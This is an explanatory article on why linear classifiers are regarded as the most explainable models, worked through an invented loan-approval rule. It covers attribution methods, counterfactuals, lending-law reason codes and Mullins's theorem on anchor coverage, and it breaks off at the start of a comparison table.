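# Why linear classifiers are thought the most explainable, and whether any formal sense makes them uniquely so

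## What is a linear classifier, and what does it mean to explain its decisions?

A classifier is a rule that gives each case a label, such as spam or not spam, approve or refuse. A linear classifier multiplies each feature of the case (a measured quantity such as income or blood pressure) by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold. Gauss, Legendre and Quetelet were already using linear regression, which predicts a number rather than a label, at the beginning of the nineteenth century (Molnar, Casalicchio and Bischl, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, 2020). Linear models are still widely used, and many people regard them as the easiest kind to explain. It is less clear whether that reputation has a formal basis. *Identifying the Most Explainable Classifier* (Mullins, 2019) proved that linear classifiers are the most explainable by one mathematical measure,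 but "explain" has several meanings, and a measure can capture only some of them.

### The formula and the picture

Write the features of a case as a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and give each feature a weight, w = (w₁, …, wₙ). The classifier computes a score,

w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and the label is 1 if the score is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The constant b is just the threshold moved to the other side: asking whether a sum exceeds 5 is the same as subtracting 5 and asking whether the result exceeds 0.

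Take an invented lender who approves a loan if

3·income − 4·debt − 5 > 0,

with income and debt both in units of 10,000. An applicant who earns 50,000 and owes 30,000 is the point (5, 3). The score is 15 − 12 − 5 = −2, so the lender refuses.

The feature space is the set of all possible inputs. With two features it is a plane, here with income on the horizontal axis and debt on the vertical axis. The applicants who score exactly 0 lie on a straight line through (3, 1) and (7, 4). The lender approves everyone below and to the right of this line and refuses everyone above and to the left, including the applicant at (5, 3), who is 0.4 units from the line.

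A flat boundary like this is called a hyperplane. With one feature it is a point on an axis, with two it is a line, and with three it is an ordinary plane. *Linear classification*, a set of teaching pages from LORIA, illustrates these cases. With more features the hyperplane can't be drawn, but its equation still has the form w·x + b = 0. Everything on one side of a hyperplane is a half-space, so a linear classifier divides feature space into two half-spaces and gives each a label. The applicant at (3, 1) is exactly on the line and so has a score of 0. This lender refuses the applicant because its rule requires a score above 0, whereas the LORIA pages put a score of 0 on the positive side. The choice hardly matters in practice, but it complicates proofs.

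In real applications the weights come from data, and there are several ways to get them. The perceptron, a method Jiang (2020), in *Linear Models*, credits to Rosenblatt in 1957, has the same form as the loan rule, and so do logistic regression and the linear support vector machine. As Mullins points out, the training method makes no difference to that form. What differs is the loss, meaning the penalty that training tries to make small. Suppose the applicant at (5, 3) would in fact have repaid, so that the score of −2 was a mistake:

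- The perceptron loss, in the version that course notes from UT Austin give, is zero for a correct label and otherwise equals the distance of the score from 0. Here it is 2.
- The support vector machine uses the hinge loss, which also penalises correct scores that clear the threshold by less than 1. Here it is 3. Lecture slides from UBC describe the full method as hinge loss plus a penalty on large weights.
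- Logistic regression uses a smooth curve that never quite reaches zero. Here the loss is ln(1 + e²), or about 2.13.

Given the same loan records, each of these methods will produce a line, but the weights, and so the lines, will usually differ.

Different formulas can also describe the same line. Doubling every number in the loan rule gives 6·income − 8·debt − 10 > 0, which leads to exactly the same decisions. But the applicant's score changes from −2 to −4, so an explanation that cites the score, or pieces of it, uses numbers that depend on the choice of formula.

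### Any classifier as a map of regions

A classifier can be described without its formula, by a map showing which label each point gets. Mullins treats a classifier as a partition of feature space, a division into sets that do not overlap and together cover the whole space. The set of all points with a given label is that label's region. The loan rule has an "approve" region and a "refuse" region, and someone with the map could predict every decision without seeing the weights. Any classifier with continuous features has a map of this kind, so very different models can be compared on equal terms.

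For a linear classifier with two labels, the regions are half-spaces, which are convex. The textbook appendix *Convex Sets* defines a convex set as one that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In the loan example, the lender refuses the applicant at (5, 3) and also one at (1, 0), who earns 10,000 and owes nothing. We can conclude without further calculation that the lender refuses everyone on the segment between them, such as the applicant at (3, 1.5).

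A decision tree need not have this property. A tree applies a series of tests, usually to one feature at a time, and the results determine the label, so each of its regions is a union of boxes. Suppose another lender checks whether income is above 40,000 and, if it is, whether debt is below 20,000, and approves only applicants who pass both tests. The "approve" region is a box with no upper limit on income, and the "refuse" region is the L shape that remains. This lender refuses the applicants at (3, 0) and (10, 3) but approves the one exactly halfway between them, at (6.5, 1.5).

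A neural network is much harder to map. It passes the features through layers of small units, each of which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a non-linear function to the result. Mullins grants that a network's regions exist like any other classifier's but calls their representation "not intuitive or clear". In the common ReLU network, each unit outputs its weighted sum if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many pieces and computes a linear function on each, so the boundary between two labels can bend wherever it crosses from one piece into the next. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) proves that counting these pieces exactly is #P-hard even for a network with a single hidden layer. This means that no fast general method exists for counting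 them unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false.

### Interpretability and explainability

Anyone who reads the loan formula can see that more income helps, more debt hurts, and an extra 10,000 of debt cancels out about 13,300 of extra income for any applicant. Mullins uses "interpretability" to mean what one can learn in this way, by inspecting a model's structure. Explainability, in the same paper, concerns single decisions. A model is explainable if one can give a reason for its behaviour at a given point, and if that reason is general enough for how people use the model.

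Not everyone uses the words this way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) comes close. It uses "interpretability" to mean the extent to which people can directly understand a model's structure and how it predicts, and "explainability" to refer to techniques that produce explanations of the predictions, typically afterwards and sometimes without access to the model's internals. Physicists may use "explainability" differently. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) reserves it for the ability to connect a model with existing knowledge of the subject. By that standard, the loan rule would be interpretable at a glance, but explainable only if somebody could relate the 3 and the −4 to what is known about why borrowers default.

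Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three views in the literature. Some writers hold that interpretable models are explainable by default, some hold that explainable models are interpretable by default, and some treat the terms as synonyms. Practitioners also disagree. In an interview study, *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), seven of the 15 participants considered the terms interchangeable, although ten tied interpretability to understanding a model's inner workings. Mullins's division is the most useful for linear classifiers, because the weights describe the whole rule while the refused applicant wants to know about one refusal.

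### Three ways to explain one refusal

Researchers have developed several forms of explanation that the lender could give the applicant at (5, 3). Three matter most for linear classifiers, and they lead to noticeably different explanations even for a rule this small.

**Feature attribution** gives each feature a number for its share in the output, always relative to some baseline. Reading the numbers off the terms of the sum gives +15 for income, −12 for debt and −5 for the constant, which compares the applicant with a person who has no income and no debt. Suppose that we instead use the average applicant as the baseline, and that this applicant is at (6, 2), with a score of 5. The refused applicant scores 7 less, 3 because of lower income and 4 because of higher debt. Income now counts against the applicant, although it counted in their favour under the first baseline.

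Much work on attribution uses the Shapley value, an idea from game theory. As Vidal and Ferry describe it, the method takes every possible set of the other features, calculates how much the output changes when the feature in question is added to that set, and averages the changes. With (6, 2) as the baseline, changing income from 6 to 5 lowers the score by 3 whether debt is still at its average of 2 or already at 3, so income's Shapley value is −3. The same calculation gives −4 for debt. The order in which the features change doesn't matter, because in a weighted sum a change in one feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others.

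**A sufficient reason** is a set of the applicant's feature values that fixes the label whatever the other features are. Marques-Silva, Gerspacher and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay*, add that dropping any value from the set should break the guarantee. (They call the result a PI-explanation; others call it an "abductive explanation".) An income of 50,000 does not guarantee refusal on its own, because someone with that income and no debt would score 10. A debt of 30,000 does not either, because someone with that debt and an income of 100,000 would score 13. The only sufficient reason is therefore income and debt together, which is correct but not very informative. The explanation is more informative for an applicant at (1, 3). An income of 10,000 guarantees refusal by itself, because the score is −2 even with no debt,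 and debt cannot fall below zero.

That last step used the range of a feature, and changing that range can change the explanation even if the rule stays the same. Marques-Silva and colleagues give every numerical feature a lower and an upper bound. If the loan scheme were open only to people earning up to 55,000, the best possible score for anyone owing 30,000 would be 16.5 − 12 − 5 = −0.5, so the debt of the applicant at (5, 3) would then be a sufficient reason for refusal.

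**A counterfactual** is a changed input that would have received the other label. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactuals as explanations that people could act on. Their first example is also a refused loan, where the applicant's income was £30,000 and £45,000 would have been enough. They wanted the change to be as small as possible. For the applicant at (5, 3), either lowering debt below 25,000 or raising income above about 56,670 would change the decision.

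Which change is smallest depends on how one measures. By straight-line distance on the graph, the shortest path across the boundary is perpendicular to it, so the applicant would earn just over 2,400 more and owe just over 3,200 less. That change adds up to just over 5,600, so if the measure is the total amount of money, paying off a little over 5,000 of debt alone is smaller. If the measure is the number of features changed, changing either income or debt alone is smaller than changing both. Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) note in *Unifying Formal Explanations* that under this last measure, counterfactuals coincide with what they call contrastive reasons, sets of features whose modification can flip the prediction. Wachter and colleagues do not settle on one distance, and they suggest that several different counterfactuals may often help a person more than the single closest one. Some changes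 are not open to the applicant, so Vidal and Ferry include a set of feasible inputs in their definition.

Attributions of this kind divide the score among the features, so if the lender doubles every number in the rule, the attributions double too, even though no decision changes. Doubling doesn't change sufficient reasons or counterfactuals, because they depend only on where the regions lie, the allowed ranges and the chosen distance. A theory that treats a classifier purely as a partition can therefore deal with sufficient reasons and counterfactuals, but not with these attributions, because it has no score to divide.

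### Easy for whom?

The statement that linear classifiers are easy to explain can be a claim about what people can understand. We can test that claim by showing people the rule, or an explanation of one decision, and seeing whether they can, for example, predict the next decision or spot a mistake. The result may depend on who they are and how many features there are. Zhong insists that making information about a model visible does not guarantee that anyone understands it, and that whether they do is an empirical question.

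Calling linear classifiers explainable can also be a mathematical claim. Someone defines exactly what counts as an explanation and what makes one better than another, then proves that linear classifiers always have good explanations, or ones that a computer can find quickly. This doesn't require studies with people. Molnar and colleagues similarly divide evaluations of interpretability into quantities one can calculate and studies with experts or lay people, and they report that the field has no universally accepted definition of the term.

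Either claim can hold without the other. A linear rule with 500 features has a boundary as flat as the loan rule's, so anything provable from flatness alone also holds for it. But hardly anyone could keep 500 weights in mind, and Molnar and colleagues accept that linear models with hundreds of features and complicated interaction terms are no longer very interpretable. The tree that requires an income above 40,000 and a debt below 20,000 has an L-shaped region that is not convex, yet most people could probably apply it without a pencil.

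## Why are linear classifiers thought to be the easiest to explain?

Surveys usually list linear models among the interpretable ones without arguing why they belong there. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that the literature recognised only decision trees, rules and linear models as interpretable. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning* (2020) calls it "convention" to see linear regression and decision trees as transparent and deep learning as opaque. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, a primer for clinical researchers, give nearly the same list, classing linear and logistic regression, trees and rule-based models as transparent by design.

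None of these lists puts linear models above trees or rules, so the belief that linear models are the easiest of all goes further than the lists do. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) criticizes many papers for treating claims about interpretability as axioms. *Methods and Models for Interpretable Linear Classification* (Ustun and Rudin, 2014) quotes Pazzani's older complaint that claims about which type of model is easiest to understand are conflicting and unfounded. Still, there are real arguments for the belief, and they depend on quite different assumptions.

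### One term per feature

The most common argument starts from the sum. Take any input x and a reference input r. The constant b cancels, and the difference between the two scores is

s(x) − s(r) = w₁(x₁ − r₁) + … + wₙ(xₙ − rₙ).

A linear classifier's score has a separate term for each feature and no terms that combine features, so the score difference of −7 between the refused applicant at (5, 3) and the average applicant at (6, 2) divides exactly into −3 for income and −4 for debt.

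Three well-known attribution methods all produce these two numbers, although they work differently:

- Occlusion resets one feature to its reference value and records how much the score changes. With the average income of 6, the refused applicant would score 1 instead of −2, so income contributed −3. With the average debt of 2, the score would be 2, so debt contributed −4.
- Integrated gradients follows the straight line from the reference to the applicant. For each feature, it multiplies the total change in the feature by the average slope of the score along that line. The slope of a linear score is the same everywhere, namely the weight, so the results are 3 × (−1) and −4 × 1.
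- Baseline Shapley values are −3 and −4 as well, since the order in which the features change makes no difference to a weighted sum.

The agreement is easy to lose. Suppose another lender looks at debt as a percentage of income. This ratio is 33.3% for the average applicant and 60% for the refused one, a difference of 26.7 percentage points. The three methods now divide it as follows:

| Method | Linear score: income | Linear score: debt | Debt ratio: income | Debt ratio: debt | Debt ratio: sum |
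|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | −3 | −4 | 10.0 | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| Integrated gradients | −3 | −4 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 26.7 |
| Baseline Shapley values | −3 | −4 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 26.7 |

The occlusion figures add up to more than the difference they are meant to explain. The other two methods give the right total (the integrated gradients figures add up to 26.7 before rounding), but they divide it slightly differently, and the applicant has no obvious way to choose between them. With a linear score, all three methods would give the same figures.

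Linear models share two of these advantages with other models. SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values, gives contributions that add up to the right total for any model. In an example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's risk is 15%, and SHAP might divide the extra 5 points into +2 for age, +4 for blood pressure and −1 for medication. The three methods also agree for a generalized additive model, which replaces each term wᵢxᵢ with a curve fᵢ(xᵢ). As long as the curves are smooth, all three split the difference into the same terms, fᵢ(xᵢ) − fᵢ(rᵢ). But only linear scores have constant effects, so that an extra 10,000 of debt lowers every applicant's score by the same 4 points, whatever they already owe.

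The argument also applies only to the score, not to what people may care about more, such as a probability. Logistic regression turns the score into a probability with an S-shaped curve, which gives the average applicant a 99% chance of repaying and the refused applicant 12%. Occlusion now attributes 61 percentage points of the drop to income and 76 to debt, a total of 137, but the actual drop is 87. This is why Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models*, read the weights of a logistic model on the log-odds scale, where the terms still add up.

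Finally, explaining a single case requires someone to choose a reference input to compare it with. The same paper multiplies each weight by the feature's value, which amounts to comparing the case with an input of all zeros. This is sensible in its Covid-19 diagnosis example, because the features are standardised and zero is the average patient. It is less sensible for the loan, where zero means no income and no debt.

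### The shortest way across the boundary

The geometric argument concerns the smallest change in the features that would bring a score of s to 0. Any change δ that does this must satisfy w·δ = −s. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, |w·δ| is at most ‖w‖‖δ‖, where ‖·‖ denotes length, so δ must be at least |s|/‖w‖ long. It can be that short only if it is parallel to w.

For the loan rule, w = (3, −4) has length 5, so the applicant at (5, 3) is 2/5 = 0.4 from the boundary. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is 0.4 × (3, −4)/5 = (0.24, −0.32), which moves the applicant to (5.24, 2.68). Any further step in the same direction gets the loan.

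In this calculation, every refused applicant gets the same direction, 3 parts more income to 4 parts less debt, and only the distance, which the score shows, depends on where they started. With a neural network, the direction may differ from one applicant to another. Researchers often explain a neural network's decisions about images with a saliency map, which uses the slope of the output at one image to highlight the pixels that matter most. Lipton warns that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, and contrasts this with linear models, where the relationships are global.

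The weakness of this argument is that the shortest change depends on the units of measurement. Straight-line distance treats 10,000 of income and 10,000 of debt as equally large changes because the example measures both in units of 10,000. If the lender recorded income in thousands instead, the weights would be 0.3 and −4. The rule would make the same decisions, but w would point in a different direction, and the shortest change along it for this applicant would be about 37 more in income and 4,970 less in debt.

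The shortest change may also be impossible. An applicant who earns 10,000 and owes nothing, at (1, 0), also has a score of −2 and is 0.4 from the boundary. The shortest route to the boundary would require a debt of −3,200. This applicant can reach the boundary only by raising their income to about 16,670.

It also isn't clear that pointing everyone in the same direction is the best advice. The earlier tree requires an income above 40,000 and a debt below 20,000. An applicant who earns 30,000 and owes nothing needs to earn more, and one who earns 100,000 and owes 30,000 needs to owe less. The tree's advice differs between them, but each has only one feature to change, which many people would find easier than changing both in the proportion 3 to 4.

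### A short description of the whole rule

A linear classifier with n features needs n weights and one constant, so n + 1 numbers describe everything it does. With 20 yes-or-no features, that is 21 numbers, while a table listing the decision for every possible case would have 2²⁰ rows, or more than a million. Giving a weight to each pair of features would add 190 numbers to the linear rule.

The argument assumes that fewer numbers mean less work for the reader. This is partly true, but the count is hard to compare across types of model. In their 2018 survey, Guidotti and colleagues report that researchers measure the complexity of a linear model by its non-zero weights, of a tree by its depth, and of a rule by the number of its conditions. Nobody has established how many weights are as hard to take in as one more level of a tree. The survey concludes that judging one representation more complex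 than another can be very subjective. In the loan example, the tree uses fewer numbers than the linear rule, since it needs only two thresholds while the linear rule has two weights and a constant.

### Points and reasons in practice

People have long used linear rules where they must justify decisions. Lipton notes that FICO, the US credit-scoring company, cited interpretability as a reason for using logistic regression in its credit models. Clinicians add up points to estimate a patient's risk, as with the APACHE III score for deaths in intensive care. Vidal and Ferry count such scoring systems, along with generalized additive models, among the easiest models to understand. They attribute this to the absence of interactions between features. Each feature adds its points regardless of the others, and the user compares the total with a threshold.

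Many of these scores, however, are not linear in the original measurements. FICO's model divides quantities such as the debt ratio and the average age of accounts into ranges and gives each range its own weight. The score is linear in the yes-or-no features that record whether the ratio is in a given range, but it jumps when the ratio moves between ranges. On a graph of the original quantities, the boundary looks like a staircase. The long use of scorecards is therefore better evidence that adding up points is easy to explain than that flat boundaries are.

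US law shows how lenders can use an applicant's points on each factor to explain a refusal. Regulation B requires a lender who refuses credit to disclose the principal reasons. The official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9* from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), describes two ways to find them in a credit-scoring system. Both identify the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below an average. One uses the average for all applicants, and the other uses the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the passing mark. Other methods are acceptable if they give substantially similar results. According to the commentary, disclosing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The CFPB amended Regulation B effective July 21, 2026, but the three changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern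 disparate impact, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programs, not these methods.

Both methods use the additive argument, but with different references. The applicant at (5, 3) gets 15 points for income and −12 for debt. If the average of all applicants is (6, 2), the average points are 18 and −8. The applicant is 3 points below average on income and 4 below on debt, so debt is the main reason. If the average of applicants who barely pass is (7, 3.9), their average points are 21 and −15.6. The applicant is 6 points below that average on income but 3.6 above it on debt, so income is the only reason. The commentary accepts either method, so the lender can give debt or income as the main reason for rejecting the same applicant under the same rule.

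Neither method explicitly requires linearity, but each needs a separate score for each factor. An additive model already has these scores, while a lender with a neural network would have to construct them with something like SHAP. Additive models therefore make it easier to comply with the rules, and part of their popularity in lending may come from that convenience rather than from how well applicants understand them.

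### Linear stand-ins for other models

Researchers also use linear models to explain models that are not linear. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations). To explain a model's output for a given input, LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the input, records the original model's output for each one, and fits a linear model with few non-zero weights to the results. The user reads these weights as an explanation of how the original model behaves near that input.

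This works because most smooth functions are nearly linear over a small region. Near the applicant at (5, 3), the debt ratio falls at a rate of 12 percentage points per 10,000 of extra income and rises at a rate of 20 per 10,000 of extra debt, so a linear model with weights −12 and 20 is a good substitute there. Near an applicant at (10, 3), the weights would have to be −3 and 10, so the first applicant's explanation would be badly wrong for the second.

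LIME's popularity shows how widely researchers believe that people understand linear models, but it isn't evidence that they do, because the method is built on that assumption. A linear model that stands in for another model also needs what Guidotti and colleagues call fidelity, which is how accurately it imitates the model it explains. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019) warn in *The Price of Interpretability* that a simple approximation may be almost as accurate as the original model overall and still behave very differently on some inputs. A linear classifier that makes the decision itself has perfect fidelity automatically, because it is the model being explained.

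### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton separates three senses in which a model can be transparent, and the arguments above don't all support the same one.

**Simulatability** means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the prediction. Large models of every kind fail this test, and Lipton concludes that linear models, rules and trees are not intrinsically interpretable. A linear model with very many features could be less transparent than a compact neural network.

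**Decomposability** means that each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. The additive argument and the point-by-point reasoning of the credit rules both fall under this category. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a benchmark study that still uses Lipton's categories, counts linear models as decomposable because every feature has a single weight whose sign and size indicate its contribution. Lipton also requires each input to make sense individually. A borrower may understand a weight of 2.3 on "income" but won't understand the same weight on an unnamed combination of 40 measurements. Even familiar features can have misleading weights, because a weight depends on which other features are in the model.

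**Algorithmic transparency** concerns training. Lipton writes that for linear models, we understand the shape of the error surface and can prove that training will converge to a unique solution, whereas nobody could give such guarantees in advance for deep networks. The guarantee of a unique solution holds for many standard linear methods, but not all. The perceptron stops as soon as its line separates the training examples, and the line it finds can depend on the order of the examples.

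The geometric argument fits none of these senses well, because it concerns how the classifier behaves rather than how a person follows its workings. Linear stand-ins also fall outside these senses. Lipton classes them as post-hoc explanations, which describe a finished model's predictions without necessarily showing how it works.

Lipton concludes that linear models are "not strictly more interpretable" than deep neural networks. They have more algorithmic transparency, but it is not unusual for them to lose simulatability because they have too many features, or decomposability because the features are heavily engineered. Deep networks can often work with raw or lightly processed data, whereas a linear model may need elaborate hand-made features to be as accurate. Lipton cites his own work with colleagues on medical time series, where linear models could approach the accuracy of a recurrent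 neural network only at the expense of decomposability. He grants that linear models seem to have the better record in studying the natural world, but knows of no theoretical reason for this.

The verdict is about linear models in general, so a linear model with few, meaningful features may still be very easy to explain, as the loan rule is. A neural network that used only income and debt might not be hard to map either, but it wouldn't have a single weight for each feature.

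### Some linear rules are easier than others

One lender might approve a loan if 3·income − 4·debt − 5 > 0, and another if 2.87·income − 4.13·debt − 4.91 > 0. Both rules are linear and their boundaries are almost in the same place, but most people could apply only the first in their heads, so something other than linearity must make it easier.

Ustun and Rudin name three qualities that practitioners adjust to make a linear classifier more interpretable. The first is sparsity, meaning few non-zero weights. They cite the psychologist George Miller's estimate that people can handle only about five to nine items at once, but add that a model can be so sparse that it oversimplifies the problem. The second is expository power, which they associate with small whole-number weights because these make it easy to compare the influence of different features. The third is monotonicity, meaning that each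 weight has the sign experts expect. To illustrate it, they use Rüping's example of "rhinoceroses can fly", a statement that people understand but don't believe.

Their method builds these qualities into training. In one version, it looks for whole-number weights that minimise

(share of training cases misclassified) + C × (number of non-zero weights).

The constant C sets how much another feature must reduce the error rate for the method to include it. With C = 0.01, the reduction must be more than one percentage point. Ustun and Rudin used this approach to build a tool for diagnosing sleep apnea. They also prove that the weights can be restricted to a suitable set of whole numbers without reducing accuracy on the training data, although the numbers might not be small.

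Under Lipton's categories, rules of this kind are easier to simulate but harder to train. Vidal and Ferry note that choosing the best subset of features is NP-hard even for linear regression, so no fast general method exists unless P = NP. According to Ustun and Rudin, early attempts to minimise the number of misclassified cases exactly were feasible only for datasets of up to 200 examples. Solvers have improved greatly since, but the linear models that people find easiest to read still lack the simple training that gives linear models their clearest advantage over neural networks.

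Even for one fixed set of weights, some explanations are better than others. Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Explanations of Linear Models*, treat an explanation as a coordinate path: a sequence of linear models that starts with all weights at zero, changes one weight at a time, and ends at the model in question. Their example predicts a child's age from height and weight, both normalised:

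age = 2.12·height − 0.94·weight.

The negative sign is surprising, because heavier children tend to be older. It arises because height and weight are strongly correlated. The mean squared error is 2.04 with both weights at zero and 0.25 for the finished model, but what happens in between depends on the path:

| Path | Error after each step |
|---|---|
| Height first, then weight | 1.13, 0.25 |
| Weight first, then height | 4.74, 0.25 |
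| Height at 1.70, then weight, then height corrected to 2.12 | 0.60, 0.43, 0.25 |

Someone who hears about weight first gets an intermediate model that is worse than no model. Both paths take two steps and end at the same formula, but starting with height is clearly the better explanation.

Whether the three-step path is better still depends on how much one minds a longer explanation. Bertsimas and colleagues score a path by adding up its errors, with the error at step k multiplied by γᵏ, and a lower total is better. With γ = 1, the three-step path scores better, at 1.28 against 1.38. With γ = 2, errors at later steps count for more, and the two-step path that starts with height scores better, at 3.26 against 4.92. As γ grows, the number of steps comes to matter most, and the shortest path to a linear model has exactly as many steps as the model has non-zero weights. Sparsity, the usual measure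 of simplicity, is therefore one extreme of a family of measures. The example is a regression, but the same construction works for a classifier if one replaces the squared error with a classification loss.

The definition of a step is also a choice. In *The Price of Interpretability*, Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that each step could add a single point to a scoring system. The weights of the loan rule, 3 and −4, take two steps if a step can set a weight to any value, but seven if each step moves a weight by one point. For decision trees, the framework counts each new split as a step. The tree that tests income and then debt has two splits, so it takes as many steps as the loan rule under the first definition and five fewer under the second. But the framework gives no reason to think that a split takes as much effort to follow as a weight.

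## Is there a theorem that makes the linear classifier the most explainable?

There is, if we define an explanation as a ball of inputs that all get the same label, and count a bigger ball as a better explanation. Mullins proved that linear classifiers are then the only classifiers with explanations of unlimited size for every input. The theorem concerns only which inputs get which label, not weights, scores or training. The proof is short, and much of the argument is in the definitions.

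### Regions, and a set too small to matter

Mullins works in n-dimensional space, where every list of n numbers is a possible input, including lists that no applicant could have, such as one with a negative income. Mullins also treats discrete features, such as number of children, as continuous, because many common models do.

A classifier is a partition of this space into label regions and one further set, the refinement set, whose points have no label. The refinement set may be empty. If it isn't, it must be negligible in two ways:

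- It must have measure zero, which means that boxes of as small a total volume as one likes can cover it. In the plane, a line segment of length 10 fits into a strip 0.001 wide with an area of 0.01, and the strip could be narrower still. If the data have a probability density, the chance of meeting a point in such a set is zero.
- It must be meagre. A set is nowhere dense if every ball, however small, contains a smaller ball that misses the set completely. A line in the plane has this property, because there is always room for a small disc beside it. A meagre set is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, that is, of as many as one could number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

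A negligible set can still be spread everywhere, as the rational numbers (the fractions) are. We can list them all, and each on its own is nowhere dense, so together they are meagre. If we put an interval of length 0.005 around the first, one of length 0.0025 around the second, and so on, halving each time, the intervals cover them all with a total length of at most 0.01. The same method works for any positive total, however small, so the rationals also have measure zero.

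The definition requires both conditions because neither alone guarantees that a set is small. Mullins (2023), in *The Shape of Explanations*, notes that the number line can be divided into a meagre set and a set of measure zero. If either condition alone were enough, the whole line would consist of two negligible sets.

For the loan rule, the refinement set is the line where applicants score exactly 0. Applicants fall on this line with probability zero only if incomes and debts vary continuously. A lender who records both in round thousands may well see a few there, such as the one at (3, 1).

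### Explanations as balls

The idea of an anchor comes from Anchors, a practical method that Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2018 to explain single predictions by rules, such as "income below 20,000 and debt above 10,000". *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) describes the method as looking for the rule with the greatest coverage at a prescribed precision. Coverage is the share of cases that the rule applies to, and precision is the share of those cases that get the same label as the one being explained. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) tested a forerunner of the method on classifiers made of 400 decision trees. Simple rules covered 65% of the input space on one dataset and 81% on another, with high precision. The paper lists as a main advantage over LIME's linear explanations that people can see which cases a rule covers.

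Mullins uses the same terms but defines them differently. An anchor for a point x is an open ball that contains x and lies entirely inside x's label region. An open ball B(c, r) is the set of all points closer than r to the centre c, so with two features it is a disc without its rim. Every point in the anchor has the same label as x, so the precision is always perfect. The ball doesn't have to be centred on x, and the theorem depends on this.

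The shape has to be simple enough for its definition to describe what its points have in common. The points in a ball, for example, are all close to the same centre. Without this requirement, the whole "refuse" region would qualify as an explanation, since any part of the region that contains the applicant is a sufficient condition for refusal, including all of it. But telling applicants that they fall somewhere in that region only repeats that they were refused.

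Mullins also gives a topological reason for choosing balls. Every open set is a union of countably many open balls, which puts balls among the simplest sets in a standard ranking of how hard sets are to define. But this is equally true of open boxes, and the 2023 paper accepts that explanations can take nearly any shape when the features are continuous. The argument therefore doesn't require balls, and another shape could give a different result.

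The coverage of an anchor is its radius, and the coverage at a point x is

C(x) = sup { r : some ball B(c, r) contains x and lies in x's label region }.

The supremum ("sup") is the smallest number that none of these radii exceeds. The definition uses it instead of a maximum because there may be no largest ball. If x has no anchor, its coverage is 0, and if the radii have no upper limit, its coverage is infinite.

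The tree that approves incomes above 40,000 with debts below 20,000 is an example of finite coverage. In units of 10,000, an applicant who earns 60,000 and owes 10,000 is at (6, 1). The disc of radius 5 around (9, −3) touches both sides of the approval region and has the applicant on its rim. Discs with a radius slightly below 5 can contain the applicant without crossing a side, but discs with a radius above 5 cannot, so the coverage is 5.

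According to Mullins, a larger ball is a better explanation because it is more general and therefore a stronger reason for the label. The paper illustrates this with a decision tree that has overfitted, meaning that it has learned a quirk of its training data. Suppose our tree's training data included one borrower who repaid a loan despite earning 30,000 and owing 40,000, and the tree therefore approves everyone in a square 2,000 wide around that borrower. The lender approves both an applicant inside the square and the one at (6, 1), but the first has a coverage of at most 0.1 and the second has a coverage of 5, so the reason for approving the first is much weaker.

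But high coverage is not evidence that a classifier is right, and Mullins does not suggest that it is. If the lender reversed every sign in the loan rule, every applicant off the boundary would get the opposite decision but have the same coverage as before.

### From single points to a whole classifier

Mullins summarises each classifier by its pointwise coverage, which consists of the infimum and the supremum of its coverage over all labelled points (roughly, its smallest and largest coverage). This avoids comparing two classifiers at every point, which would take infinitely many comparisons with no obvious way to combine the results.

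At the bottom of the scale, the largest coverage is 0, so no point has an anchor. Mullins's example, which is unlikely to arise in practice, is a classifier with a single feature that gives one label to rational numbers and another to irrational numbers. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so no interval is an anchor. At the top of the scale, even the smallest coverage is infinite, which is called infinite pointwise coverage. Every labelled point then lies in arbitrarily large balls that contain only points with its own label.

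An ordinary linear classifier doesn't reach the maximum because of its boundary. The lender refuses the applicant at (3, 1), who scores exactly 0, but any disc containing this applicant also contains people the lender approves. The coverage at that point is therefore 0, so the loan rule's smallest coverage is also 0.

Every other classifier that uses more than one label and labels every point has the same problem. If each point had an anchor, each label region would be an open set, but n-dimensional space can't be divided into two or more non-empty open sets that don't overlap. Some point therefore has no anchor, so the smallest coverage would be 0 for all these classifiers and couldn't distinguish between them. Mullins avoids this by moving the boundary into the refinement set.

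Moving a negligible set can also reduce coverage. Mullins shows that moving all points with rational coordinates into the refinement set reduces coverage to 0 everywhere, because every ball contains such points. This happens even if the lender refuses everyone. Any income or debt written out in full as a decimal is rational, so this "negligible" set would contain every applicant the lender records.

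### The theorem

A refined linear classifier consists of two open half-spaces, each with its own label, and a refinement set that is the hyperplane between them. Mullins's theorem is:

*A classifier with more than one label has infinite pointwise coverage if and only if it is a refined linear classifier.*

It helps to see how some other classifiers fall short. In this table, the boundaries of the first four are in the refinement set:

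| Classifier | Smallest coverage | Largest coverage |
|---|---|---|
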